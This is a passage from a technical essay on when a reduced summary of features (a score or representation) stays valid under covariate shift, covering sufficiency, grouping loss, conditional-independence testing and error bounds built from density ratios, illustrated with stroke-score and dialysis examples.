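- Inverse: X has the same distribution given Y and R(X) as given R(X) alone.
- Joint: Y and X are independent given R(X).

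X and Y have a joint distribution here, so the three conditions are equivalent. The forward condition is Tasche's. The inverse condition also makes sense when Y is not random, and it becomes Fisher's definition of sufficiency if we replace Y with θ and X with the complete data set.

Anyone with the data can compute a sufficient statistic in Fisher's sense, such as the number of heads, but Adragni and Cook point out that a sufficient reduction may contain unknown parameters. In the example with two normal classes, computing the weighted sum x·(m₁ − m₀) requires estimates of the class means.

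The inverse condition can also be used to look for failures of sufficiency in source data. If the stroke score were sufficient, patients with the same score who later have a stroke would have the same mix of ages and diagnoses as those who do not. In the example of the two men, patients like the older man and patients like the younger man are equally common at a score of 2, and their risks are 3% and 1%. Patients like the older man therefore make up 75% of those who have a stroke but 49.5% of those who do not, so the score is not sufficient.

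### Does the summary have to be invertible?

A representation can be safe for general source and target distributions without being invertible, contrary to the claim by Johansson and colleagues. The sum in the earlier four-cell example is one counterexample. Another is in their own example of the square, where a representation that keeps only the second coordinate cannot be inverted but gives the right label everywhere.

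The claim is correct if a representation has to be safe for every possible class probability η as well as for every target, because it must then be invertible. Suppose it maps two different inputs a and b to the same value. If the source can be anything, it can have η(a) = 0.1 and η(b) = 0.9, and a target with a different mix of a and b will then have a different class probability at that value. Tasche's theorem fixes the source, and with it η, and lets only the target vary. This better describes the situation of a developer with one label to predict. Invertibility would be the right requirement for a compression method that someone chose without knowing which label others would want to predict from its output.

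The difference matters in practice because an invertible summary can't pool different patient profiles. The inputs to the stroke score allow 192 profiles, so any invertible function of them also has 192 values. A sufficient summary has to separate two profiles only if their risks differ.

### Does sufficiency carry over to the target?

Besides valid class probabilities in the target, we might also want a summary that loses no information about the label there. Jiao and colleagues (2026) prove that sufficiency in the source guarantees this too.

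They assume that some summary R*, which may be unknown, is sufficient in both populations and has the same class probabilities in both. This implies covariate shift in the full features, because

P(Y | X) = P(Y | R*) = Q(Y | R*) = Q(Y | X).

They also assume that the density ratio lies between two positive constants. Jiao and colleagues show that if a learning algorithm produces another summary T that is sufficient in the source, then T is also sufficient in the target, with the same class probabilities. The proof is close to the three steps above, which show that Q(Y=1 | T) and η(X) both equal g(T) in the target. Since η(X) is Q(Y=1 | X), T is sufficient there. This part of the argument requires the source to cover the target, but it does not require the constant bounds on the density ratio.

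The result applies to a summary fitted to data if that summary is exactly sufficient, which is a demanding condition for the output of a learning algorithm. For summaries that do not meet this condition, Jiao and colleagues give an error bound that includes a term for the average difference between the two class probabilities.

*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) contains an earlier result of this kind for minimal sufficient summaries, which keep no more detail than sufficiency requires and are therefore functions of every other sufficient summary. If the training and ideal populations contain the same feature values and differ only by covariate shift, a summary that is minimal sufficient in training is also minimal sufficient in the ideal population.

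A summary that is sufficient in the target is not always sufficient in the source. In the four-cell example, suppose that every target case has X₂ = 1. X₁ is then sufficient in the target, because X₂ no longer varies. But the class probabilities given X₁ are 0.3 and 0.7 in the source and 0.5 and 0.9 in the target. A summary can therefore be sufficient at a new hospital even though its original probabilities are wrong there and have to be re-estimated on local patients. If the density ratio is positive everywhere, as Jiao and colleagues assume, each population covers the other and sufficiency carries over both ways.

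### When the class probability itself drifts

In 2019, Clayton Scott proposed an assumption weaker than covariate shift, called covariate shift with posterior drift, in which

Q(Y=1 | X) = f(P(Y=1 | X))

for some increasing function f. Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, explain it as a condition on rankings. If a smoker is more likely to have a disease than a non-smoker in the source population, the same must be true in the target, although both probabilities may have changed.

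Tasche proves that a sufficient summary inherits this kind of drift, with the same f. If T is sufficient in the source and the source covers the target, then

Q(Y=1 | T) = f(P(Y=1 | T)).

The target's class probability given X is f(η(X)) = f(g(T)). This depends on X only through T, so averaging it over cases with the same T leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the odds of a positive label double in every cell of the four-cell example. The class probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become about 0.18, 0.67 and 0.95, which are also the new class probabilities given sums of 0, 1 and 2. Doubling the old odds given X₁, however, gives the wrong probabilities even if the four cells remain equally common. The new class probability given X₁ = 0 is (0.18 + 0.67)/2, or about 0.42, but doubling the odds of the old value, 0.3, gives 0.46.

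If some labelled target cases are available, this result can simplify recalibration. The hospital can estimate f by comparing predicted and observed risks at each value of a sufficient summary. The same curve applies to the class probability given the full features, at least over the range of risks its patients cover.

Tasche's proof never uses the assumption that f is increasing, so the result holds for any function f, as long as the target's class probability depends on the features only through the source's class probability. A new treatment that halves the risk of stroke only for patients with diabetes would violate this condition. Two patients with the same risk in the source, one with diabetes and one without, would have different risks in the target, and a summary that had grouped them would no longer be sufficient.

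### Limits of the theorem

The theorem is about all covered targets at once, and Tasche notes that a summary that is not sufficient may still be valid for some of them. For example, it is valid when selection into the target depends only on the summary. If a hospital admits patients on the basis of their stroke score alone, the risk at each score is the same among its patients as in the source, even if the score leaves out important risk factors. The selection weight depends only on T, so it cancels from P(Y | T) just as w(x) cancelled from P(Y | X). The theorem matters little when selection is known to work this way. Tasche considers it more useful when covariate shift is assumed on causal grounds, because the causal argument may require a long list of features, and the theorem gives the condition for shortening that list safely.

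Tasche also works with whole distributions rather than samples, so the theorem assumes the source's class probabilities are known exactly. It does not distinguish a summary that is almost sufficient from one that is useless. With real data, an insufficient summary can be the better choice, because ten slightly biased stroke rates, one for each score, may be closer to the truth than 192 unbiased but very noisy ones.

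Sufficiency in the source also does not constrain feature values that never occur there. If X₂ were always 0 in the source of the four-cell example, X₁ would be sufficient, with class probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. In a target where X₂ is always 1, the correct probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9. More generally, the main theorem of *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* states that when the training population contains only some of the ideal population's feature values, the ideal population's minimal sufficient summary determines the training population's on the training cases. The reverse need not be true, so a summary learned from a narrow population can be too coarse for a wider one.

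Tasche argues that the theorem is still useful as a "fatal flaw" test when the source does not cover the target, because a representation that fails even with coverage deserves little trust without it. This is a plausibility argument, since a representation that fails for some covered target might still work for a particular uncovered one, although a developer without labels from that target cannot tell whether it does.

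Passing the test is much less reassuring. In the original square example from Johansson and colleagues, the first coordinate predicts every source label perfectly. It is therefore sufficient in the source and passes the test, even though it gives the wrong label for every target case.

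## Why is sufficiency hard to achieve if the class probability itself is sufficient?

With two classes, the class probability η(X) is a single number that is always a sufficient summary. A summary is sufficient if and only if η(X) is a function of it, and η(X) is a function of itself. A record with a thousand features therefore reduces to one number without losing any information about the label. With K classes, K − 1 numbers are enough, because the class probabilities add up to one.

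η(X) is also the smallest sufficient summary. If T is sufficient, then η(X) = g(T) for some function g, so T must keep apart any two cases with different class probabilities. In the four-cell example, the sum X₁ + X₂ keeps apart exactly the cases that η does, while the full features also separate (0, 1) from (1, 0).

The obstacle is therefore finding the function η, not the number of dimensions. A developer needs η to compute η(X), but the summary was supposed to avoid the problem of finding it.

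### Finding η means solving the full problem

In *Calibrating sufficiently*, Tasche calls η "elusive" and compares two ways of getting class probabilities. The first is to estimate η directly from all the features, which usually takes a huge dataset if there are many of them. The second is to learn a score and then estimate the class probability given that score, which is much easier because the score is a single variable.

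Wicke and colleagues, for example, observed about five strokes per patient profile but about 96 per score. However, the rates for the scores are valid for every covered target only if patients with the same score have the same risk, and checking this requires comparing the risks of the individual profiles.

A developer who already knew η would have less need for a summary. A short one might still be convenient, but it would not save the work of estimating η. In practice, developers use summaries that are easier to construct, and the usual ones are not guaranteed to be sufficient.

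### Yes-or-no classifiers and bins

A yes-or-no classifier has two outputs, so it can be sufficient only if η takes at most two values. This rules out every such classifier if η varies gradually with a feature, as it does in most models of risk, because η then takes infinitely many values. Tasche argues that it is enough for at least one feature to have a continuous distribution and be related to the label, but that premise is slightly too weak. In the square example from Johansson and colleagues, both coordinates are continuous, but η is always 0 or 1, so the sign of the second coordinate is sufficient.

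A binned score has the same problem, since a summary with k bins can be sufficient only if η takes at most k values. In Tasche's earlier example with a normally distributed feature, η is 0.38 at X = 1 and 0.74 at X = 2, so a bin that covers this range mixes cases with very different class probabilities. Narrower bins mix a smaller range of probabilities, but any bin in which η rises still mixes different ones. The age bands of the stroke score are bins too. If risk rises steadily with age, patients aged 65 and 74 have different risks but get the same point for age.

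A classifier can at best indicate whether η is above one threshold. Knowing this for every threshold between 0 and 1 would recover η, because η equals the share of thresholds below it. Tasche therefore suggests averaging many classifiers, each trained with a different weighting of the two kinds of error. This means solving many classification problems instead of one, all with the full features.

### Summaries built without the label, or for another one

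Some dimension-reduction methods ignore the label. The best known, principal component analysis, finds the direction in which the features vary most and keeps each case's position along it. The result can keep almost all of the variance and still lose all the information the features carry about the label.

Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are independent in the source and normally distributed with mean 0. X₁ has variance 100, X₂ has variance 1, and the class probability depends only on X₂:

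η(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−3x₂)).

The first principal component is X₁, which accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the total variance. But X₁ is independent of the label, so the class probability given X₁ is 0.50 at every value. Now suppose the mean of X₂ is 1 in the target and nothing else changes. Averaging η over the new distribution gives a class probability of about 0.81 at every value of X₁, so the source probability of 0.50 is wrong for the whole target, even though the distribution of X₁ has not changed.

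The choice of component also depends on the units. If someone recorded X₂ in units a hundred times smaller, its variance would be 10,000 and the first component would be X₂, which is sufficient. Changing the units does not affect what can be learned about the label from a feature, so variance does not reliably indicate sufficiency. Methods that use the label to choose the projection avoid this particular failure.

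A summary can also fail when it is used for a different label from the one its developers had in mind. Suppose the four-cell example has a second label, bleeding, with a class probability of 0.2 when X₂ = 0 and 0.6 when X₂ = 1. The sum X₁ + X₂ is sufficient for the original label but not for bleeding. Among source cases with a sum of 1, half have X₂ = 1, so the probability of bleeding is 0.40. In the target, 80% of those cases have X₂ = 1, so the probability rises to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52.

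Changing the loss function, which sets the penalty for each wrong prediction, does not cause this problem. Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023) prove in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* that a summary is sufficient if and only if it allows predictions as good as the full features do under every loss function. Their theorem extends the result of Devroye and colleagues from two classes to labels of any kind. Good predictions under a single loss function do not guarantee sufficiency. For example, if the label is the cost of a patient's treatment, a summary that determines the expected cost is enough to minimize squared error. But two patients with the same expected cost can have different chances of an extremely high bill, so the summary may not be sufficient.

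### A calibrated score can be useless

Calibration is much weaker than sufficiency. A score that equals the class prior for every case is calibrated, although it contains no information about individual cases.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with one feature that has two equally common values. The class probability is 0.9 at one value and 0.1 at the other, and the score is always 0.5. Half of all cases are positive, so the score is perfectly calibrated. But in a target population where 80% of cases have the first value, the share of positive cases is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, while the score is still 0.5.

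The Brier score, the average squared difference between a score S and the label, makes the distinction precise. Let C = P(Y=1 | S) be the class probability given the score. Then

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − η(X))²] + E[η(X)(1 − η(X))].

- E[(S − C)²] measures miscalibration. It is 0 in the example.
- E[(C − η(X))²] is the grouping loss, a term that Kull and Flach introduced. It equals the average variance of η among cases with the same score, and it is zero if and only if the score is sufficient. In the example it is 0.4² = 0.16.
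- E[η(X)(1 − η(X))] is the uncertainty that remains even with the full features. It is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the example, which brings the total to 0.25.

Developers usually check calibration by plotting the observed frequency of positive cases against the score. This plot can reveal miscalibration but not grouping loss. A perfect plot shows that the score is calibrated in the source, but not that it would stay calibrated if the mix of cases at each score changed.

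### When recalibrating a score recovers η

Recalibrating a score S means replacing it with a function of S, ideally C. This can remove the miscalibration, but it cannot reduce the grouping loss, because no function of S can separate cases with the same score. Recalibration can therefore recover η only if S is already sufficient.

Suppose a model doubles the true odds in every cell of the four-cell example. Every score is wrong, but cases with different class probabilities still have different scores. Replacing each score with the observed frequency of positives among cases with that score recovers η.

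According to *Calibrating sufficiently*, a score is sufficient if it ranks cases exactly as η does, so that one case scores lower than another if and only if its class probability is lower. Zadrozny and Elkan wrote in 2002 that most supervised learning methods produce scores that rank cases from least to most probable. Tasche finds this very plausible for the class probability given the score, but much less so for the class probability given all the features. Ranking by the class probability given all the features would require the score to order every pair of cases correctly and to give two cases the same value only if their class probabilities were equal.

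Naive Bayes, a method that treats the features as independent within each class, often fails this test. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed in each class, with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The mean of X₁ is 0 in the negative class and 2 in the positive class, while the mean of X₂ is 0 in both. η then increases with X₁ − 0.5X₂, because the two features tend to rise together and a high value of X₁ is weaker evidence of a positive label if X₂ is high too. Naive Bayes ignores the correlation, and X₂ alone has the same distribution in both classes, so the naive Bayes score depends only on X₁. Recalibration gives the right class probability given X₁ but cannot recover the information in X₂. Tasche plots a similar example with positively correlated features and 10% positive cases. Perfect recalibration removes part of the naive Bayes score's excess error, and the rest is grouping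 loss.

Sometimes developers have to recalibrate for a new population without any labels from it. For example, a lender may adjust older default probabilities to match an estimate of the overall default rate among its current borrowers. Many methods for doing this apply a single function to the source's η. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, calls the assumption behind them "rather strong", because it holds only if the source's η is also sufficient in the target. Under covariate shift, η remains sufficient as long as the source covers the target, but a recession that hits some industries harder than others could violate the assumption.

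### Why sufficiency is hard to test

Sufficiency means that the label is conditionally independent of the features given T. A good test of this would seldom reject a sufficient summary (a low false alarm rate) and usually reject an insufficient one (high power). *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no test can do both if the conditioning variable is continuous and there are no further assumptions. If a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution, its power is at most 5% against every alternative, whatever the sample size, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

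The proof works because a continuous variable can hide information in its later digits. Suppose a developer keeps one continuous feature and drops another that affects the label. Shah and Peters construct a second population that looks almost the same, except that later digits of the kept feature encode the dropped one. The kept feature is sufficient in this second population because its digits determine the dropped feature. If the encoding starts at a late enough digit, a given test at a given sample size behaves almost identically in both populations. A test that often correctly rejects sufficiency in the first population therefore also often wrongly rejects it in the second.

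The theorem applies directly to selecting a subset of features, because we are then testing whether the dropped features matter given the kept ones. It also applies to a weighted sum of features, since a change of coordinates can turn the sum into a feature. The label can be discrete, as in classification, but the summary has to be continuous. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) has a version for any conditioning variable that takes no single value with positive probability.

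If the summary has only a few values, as the stroke score does, one can test for ordinary independence within each group of cases that share a value and combine the results. But such a summary cannot be sufficient when risk varies continuously. A continuous score can be sufficient, but by the theorem, no useful test of its sufficiency exists without further assumptions.

Most tests in use have a weaker guarantee. For each conditionally independent distribution, the false alarm rate eventually settles at or below 5% as the sample grows, but how long this takes can depend on the distribution. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that for every test with this guarantee, there are failures of conditional independence against which its power stays barely above 5% as the sample grows. Two earlier papers claimed results that would imply a test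 without this limitation, but their proofs were wrong.

Györfi and colleagues asked whether a universal test of sufficiency exists. Sutherland applies the theorem to feature selection and shows that none exists for selected features, at least when the label is continuous, as the proof assumes. Useful tests are still possible under the weaker guarantee. Sutherland constructs one whose power eventually exceeds 5% against every alternative and approaches 100% when the dependence is above a threshold chosen in advance.

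Assumptions about the data can also restore a test's power. In *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (2020), Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman assume that the distributions of the other variables change gradually with the conditioning variable, which rules out information hidden in distant digits. They can then divide the conditioning variable into bins and test within each one. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) replaces smoothness with a shape constraint, for example that a dropped feature tends to increase with the summary. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) describes other options, including a known or accurately estimated distribution of one variable given the conditioning variable. This option suits classification because the distribution of the features given the summary does not involve the label, so a developer can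 estimate it from unlabelled records, which are often plentiful.

Györfi and colleagues also construct a test for sufficiency that makes only finitely many errors as the sample grows. They assume that the distribution of the features changes gradually with the value of the summary T. Taken literally, this condition can never hold for a continuous summary of the features. Cases with different values of T always have different features, so their feature distributions do not overlap, however close the values are. When the summary is a subset of the features, comparing the label with only the dropped features avoids the problem.

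### What source data can still reveal

Even without a universal test, source data can show that a particular summary is not sufficient. The simplest check is to fit one model to T and another to T and the full features X together, then see whether the second has lower error on held-out source cases. In the four-cell example, the best possible Brier score is 0.21 with X₁ alone and 0.17 with both features, so the grouping loss of X₁ is 0.04.

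The model that uses only T must be flexible enough to approximate P(Y=1 | T). Otherwise the larger model may predict better only because it makes better use of T. Error rates are also a poor basis for the comparison, because in this example they do not show the loss of X₂.

Finding no improvement is weak evidence of sufficiency. With five strokes per patient profile, the larger model may well have had too little data to learn what T leaves out. No realistic sample can detect very small differences in class probability, even though they rule out sufficiency. For example, the sum X₁ + X₂ would not be sufficient if the class probabilities at (0, 1) and (1, 0) were 0.5000 and 0.5001.

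Shah and Peters propose a test based on two regressions, one predicting the label from T and the other predicting a dropped feature from T. If T is sufficient, the errors of the ideal predictions are uncorrelated, so a clear correlation is evidence against sufficiency. The test is valid in large samples if, among other conditions, each fitted regression's mean squared error, measured against the ideal prediction, shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. Developers then have to judge whether two regressions are accurate, a more familiar task than judging assumptions about the whole distribution.

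In the four-cell example, keeping X₁ and dropping X₂ gives a covariance of 0.1 between the two errors, which the test would detect in a large enough sample. But the test can miss effects that cancel. Suppose instead that η is 0.2 when the two features are equal and 0.8 when they differ. Changing X₂ from 0 to 1 then raises the class probability by 0.6 when X₁ = 0 and lowers it by 0.6 when X₁ = 1. The average covariance is zero, even though X₁ alone is useless for predicting the label.

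Researchers can also estimate the grouping loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest comparing a recalibrated score with the predictions of a flexible model that uses all the features and stands in for η, but errors in that model can look like grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) estimates a lower bound instead. The method divides cases with similar scores into groups and measures how much the frequency of positive cases differs between them, with a correction for chance. For patients with a stroke score of 2, one group might have both points for age and another might have them for hypertension and diabetes. The result is a lower bound because risks can also vary within each group. The paper reports grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably under distribution shift. Recalibrating the networks' confidence scores would not remove this loss.

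## How wrong can a nearly sufficient summary be?

Few summaries are exactly sufficient, so developers usually have to hope that a nearly sufficient one is good enough. With such a summary, patients with the same score have almost the same risk, so a change in the mix of patients should do little harm. The harm depends on the shift as well as the summary. The average error in the target is at most the square root of the product of two quantities: how much accuracy is lost in the source by using the summary instead of all the features, and how much of the shift the summary doesn't capture.

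### A bound on the average error

The mismatch b is the average absolute difference between the two class probabilities, taken over target cases:

b = E_Q |Q(Y=1 | T) − P(Y=1 | T)|.

Jiao and colleagues write it as b_R for a representation R. The gap identity leads to a bound on b in three steps:

1. The difference inside the bars is Cov_P(η(X), r(X) | T) / E_P[r(X) | T]. The divisor is the density ratio of T, which is also the weight that turns an average over target values of T into an average over source values. The two cancel, so b = E_P |Cov_P(η(X), r(X) | T)|.
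2. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so the covariance at each value of T is at most √(Var_P(η | T) Var_P(r | T)).
3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the average over T, gives

**b ≤ √( E_P[Var_P(η | T)] × E_P[Var_P(r | T)] ).**

The first factor is zero if the summary is sufficient, and the second is zero if the mix of cases at each summary value does not change. In the four-cell example, keeping only X₁ groups together cells whose class probabilities lie 0.2 above and below their average, so the first factor is 0.04. The density ratios are 0.4 and 1.6, so the second factor is 0.36. The bound is √(0.04 × 0.36) = 0.12, which equals the error found earlier.

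Economists use the same product to study omitted variables. In *Long Story Short*, Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) compare a "long" regression that includes every relevant variable with a "short" one that leaves some out. The bias from leaving them out is the average product of two errors, one in the regression and one in the weights that map outcomes to the quantity of interest. If the long regression is η(X) and the long weights are r(X), their formula gives the error in the estimated class prior, which can be smaller than b because positive and negative products cancel in the average. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) applies the same formula to studies where an unrecorded variable affects who enters the sample.

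### What the summary costs in the source

The first factor is the grouping loss from the previous section, which is how much worse the Brier score is in the source when using T instead of all the features.

Pinsker's inequality links it to conditional mutual information. For a yes-or-no label, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, measured in natural units, is at least twice the squared difference between their probabilities. Averaging over source cases gives

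E_P[Var_P(η | T)] ≤ ½ I(Y; X | T).

For X₁ in the four-cell example, the lost information is 0.147 bits, or 0.102 nats. Half of 0.102 is 0.051, which is above the true value of 0.04. The lost information also equals the rise in log loss, so a developer can judge a summary by either the Brier score or log loss.

Accuracy is not enough to measure how close a summary is to being sufficient. In an experiment without distribution shift, *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) compared a network's compressed representation with the full input. Predictions from the two were equally accurate, but those from the representation had higher log loss.

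Estimates of the first factor also need care, because the lower bound from *Beyond calibration* does not give a guaranteed upper bound on b. If η is unknown, the only safe substitute is the whole Brier score of the recalibrated summary, which is usually far too large to be useful because it includes the uncertainty that no feature could remove.

### The shift that the summary hides

The second factor is the difference between two second moments:

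E_P[Var_P(r | T)] = E_P[r²] − E_P[(E_P[r | T])²].

The first term measures the shift in all the features, and the second measures the shift in the summary. Someone who compares only the distribution of T in the two populations learns only about the second term. For X₁ in the four-cell example, the terms are 1.36 and 1, so none of the shift appears in the summary.

The bound depends on the average of r², so it can hold even if r is unbounded. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, give an example where the source density is e^(−x) for positive x and the target density is xe^(−x). The density ratio is then x, which is unbounded but has variance 1 in the source, so for any summary of x the mismatch is at most the square root of the lost Brier score.

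Other shifts make the second factor infinite. If a feature is normally distributed with the same mean in both populations, E_P[r²] is infinite once the target variance is at least twice the source variance. Sometimes the density ratio does not exist. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (Wang, Deb and Mukherjee, 2025) considers a target that lies on a thin surface inside the source, such as one person's handwritten digits within a large archive of images. The archive contains similar images, but the surface has probability zero in the source, so absolute continuity fails and no bound based on r applies.

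### A rare subgroup

A summary can predict almost as well as the full features in the source and still be badly wrong in the target. Suppose that 1% of a practice's patients are on dialysis, and that the label is whether a patient enters hospital within the year, which has probability 0.9 for dialysis patients and 0.1 for everyone else. The summary gives every patient the same value, so the class probability given that value at the practice is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108.

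The Brier score is 0.0900 with the full features and 0.0963 with the summary, an increase of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.8² ≈ 0.0063. The error rate of the best classifier rises only from 10% to 10.8%. A test sample of 200 patients would include about two on dialysis, and 13% of such samples would include none.

Suppose a kidney clinic adopts the summary, and half of its patients are on dialysis. The true probability at the clinic is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50, but the practice's figure is still 0.108. The density ratio is 50 for dialysis patients and about 0.505 for the others, so its variance is 24.25. The bound is √(0.006336 × 24.25) = 0.392, which is exactly the error. When only two kinds of case share a summary value, η and r are perfectly correlated (or perfectly anticorrelated), so the second step of the proof holds with equality.

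Making the subgroup rarer in the source reduces the summary's loss there but increases its error in the target. Suppose the subgroup's share is p in the source and q in the target, and its class probability is higher than the rest of the population's by d. Using the summary then worsens the Brier score in the source by p(1 − p)d², and its error in the target is (q − p)d. With p at 0.1% instead of 1%, the loss falls to 0.00064 while the error rises to 0.399. A small loss in source accuracy, however small, therefore doesn't guarantee that the summary will be accurate in the target unless something also limits the shift.

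One possible limit is on the density ratio r. If no kind of case becomes more than M times as common, the variance of r is at most M − 1. With M = 3 and a loss of 0.0063, the mismatch is at most √(2 × 0.0063), or about 0.11. Such a limit might be justified for a hospital that draws its patients from the same towns as the practice, but not for a specialist clinic.

Labels from the clinic would correct only part of the error. The average squared difference between the practice's figure of 0.108 and the patients' actual risks is 0.314 at the clinic. Replacing 0.108 with 0.50 removes 0.154 of this. The other 0.160 remains because the summary cannot separate the two kinds of patient. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, divide the target error in the same way but measure it with Kullback–Leibler divergence. They call the correctable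 part "latent test error" and the rest "test information loss".

### Near-sufficiency in both populations

Some published results are more reassuring because they assume that the summary is nearly sufficient in the target too. *Learning to Test* (2026), a paper on detecting dynamic instability, assumes that a rule based on the representation gives the correct label in all but a small fraction of cases in each of two environments. The estimated frequency of positive cases in each environment is then off by no more than the fraction of cases the rule gets wrong there.

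In the kidney clinic example, suppose that every dialysis patient is admitted to hospital and nobody else is. A rule that predicts "no admission" for everyone is wrong for 1% of patients at the practice and 50% at the clinic. The guarantee holds in both places, but at the clinic it permits an error of 0.5. A developer without labels from the clinic would know only the 1% error rate.

Information theory gives a similar condition. Under covariate shift, knowing which population a case comes from adds no information about the label once X is known. So, given T, the population adds at most as much information about the label as the features do. Both amounts are measured in a mixture of source and target cases, so this bound is small only if T is nearly sufficient in the mixture. In an equal mixture of the practice and the clinic, 25.5% of patients are on dialysis and the lost Brier score is 0.122,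 about nineteen times the loss at the practice.

Federici and colleagues argue that reducing the information loss in training generally reduces it in the target too, because the same features are usually informative in both. This is reasonable to expect for features that matter to many source cases. Dialysis is also informative in both, but it affects so few patients at the practice that ignoring it barely raises the average loss, so a method that minimizes average loss may drop it.

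*A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) bounds the error on later prediction tasks in terms of how far a learned encoder is from sufficiency. In its classification result, the input distribution stays the same for the later task, so the result covers a change of task but not a change in population.

### Small shifts in many features

Density ratios multiply, so many modest shifts can add up to a very large one. Suppose that k source features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In the target they are still independent, but the density of each changes by the factor 1 + τ(2x − 1), so high values become more common. The second moment of the density ratio is then

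E_P[r²] = (1 + τ²/3)^k.

If τ is 0.9, the mean of each feature rises from 0.50 to 0.65, about half a standard deviation, and no value of a single feature becomes twice as common. But with 20 features, E_P[r²] is about 119.

The table gives the ceiling on b for a summary that loses 0.001 of Brier score and whose own distribution does not change.

| Number of features | E_P[r²] | Ceiling on the average error |
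|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 119 | 0.344 |
| 50 | 155,000 | no useful limit |

With 20 features, even a loss of 0.0001 allows an average error of 0.11.

*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) proves that adding features never reduces E_P[r²]. The paper uses the inverse of this quantity as an effective sample size, the fraction of the source sample that remains useful after weighting. With the 20 features above, 10,000 weighted source cases are equivalent to about 84 target cases.

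They therefore recommend reducing the features before weighting, which increases the effective sample size. But the resulting fall in the second moment is exactly the second factor of the bound. It is harmless if the discarded variation in r is unrelated to the label. Otherwise, the effective sample size improves because the weights no longer correct for part of the shift that is related to the label.

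### A ceiling, not a forecast

The actual error depends on how closely the lost differences in class probability align with the shift. Suppose a summary discards all 20 features in the example above and loses 0.001 of Brier score. If the class probability depends only on X₁, as in η(x) = 0.5 + 0.055(2x₁ − 1), the error is about 0.016, and the shifts in the other 19 features don't affect it. If the same loss comes from small, equal effects of all 20 features, all aligned with the shift, the error is about 0.073. The ceiling is 0.344 in both cases.

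The ceiling cannot be attained here, because η would have to rise in proportion to r. But r goes up to 1.9²⁰, about 376,000, and η cannot exceed 1. Chernozhukov and colleagues likewise find that their bound is sometimes the best possible and sometimes not, depending on what the observed data allow.

They also give an example in which the ceiling is positive but the bias is zero. An omitted variable U has a standard normal distribution, the treatment is U², and the outcome is a multiple of the treatment plus U. U explains all the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome, but leaving it out doesn't bias the estimated effect, because U and U² are uncorrelated.

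The first step of the proof gives a sharper bound. Only variation in r that goes with variation in η affects the covariance, so we can replace r with its average among source cases that share both T and η. For the class probability that depends only on X₁, this lowers the bound from 0.344 to 0.016, which is the true error. But computing this average requires η.

Knowing how the target population arose can help instead. Suppose that, among cases with the same summary value, no kind of case's share grows or shrinks by more than a factor of Λ. The error at that value is then at most (Λ − 1)/√Λ times the standard deviation of η there. For example, if Λ is 2 and the risks of patients with the same score have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the rate for that score is wrong by at most about 1.4 points. Chernozhukov and colleagues derive the same factor for estimates of a treatment's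 effect on those who received it. They point out that limiting the average change would be enough for a bound, and that limiting the change for every kind of case is a stronger assumption.

### How restrictive overlap becomes

A developer might try to control the second factor by assuming that the two populations overlap well. Causal inference relies on a similar assumption about treated and untreated people, and *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) works out what that assumption implies when there are many features. Its results apply here if we read "treated" as target and "untreated" as source.

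Mix equal numbers of source and target cases. Strict overlap with bound c means that, whatever a case's features are, the probability that it comes from the target lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.1, the density ratio lies between 1/9 and 9. The variance of r is then at most

1/(c(1 − c)) − 4 ≈ 7.1,

regardless of the number of features.

This solves the problem of dimension only by ruling out most high-dimensional shifts. For k independent features, the bound of 0.1 implies that the average difference between source and target means is at most √(7.1/k) standard deviations, which is 0.27 with 100 features and 0.027 with 10,000. The average difference can be larger only if the features are strongly correlated, so that a few underlying factors account for much of their variation. Even with a single feature, if it is normally distributed in both populations, strict overlap requires the two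 distributions to be identical.

Strict overlap can be checked against unlabelled data, because it implies that no classifier can tell source from target cases with accuracy above 1 − c. If a classifier reaches 95% accuracy, c cannot exceed 0.05. Dropping the cases that violate overlap may leave very few. When the best classifier is 99% accurate, at most 10% of the pooled source and target cases have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 of coming from the target. The cases that are kept also form a different population from the one the developer wanted to study.

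According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), recording more covariates usually makes it more plausible that a study has captured every relevant difference between treated and untreated people. But it also makes treatment more predictable, so overlap becomes less plausible. Adding a feature such as frailty to a hospital's data involves the same trade-off under covariate shift.

Overlap is much easier to satisfy if only a few features differ between the populations. If 1,000 features are recorded but only three shift as in the table, E_P[r²] is 1.27³, or about 2. D'Amour and colleagues also note that overlap in a summary can be enough if the outcome depends on the features only through that summary. This does not help here, because it assumes that the summary is sufficient.

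### The mismatch in a risk bound

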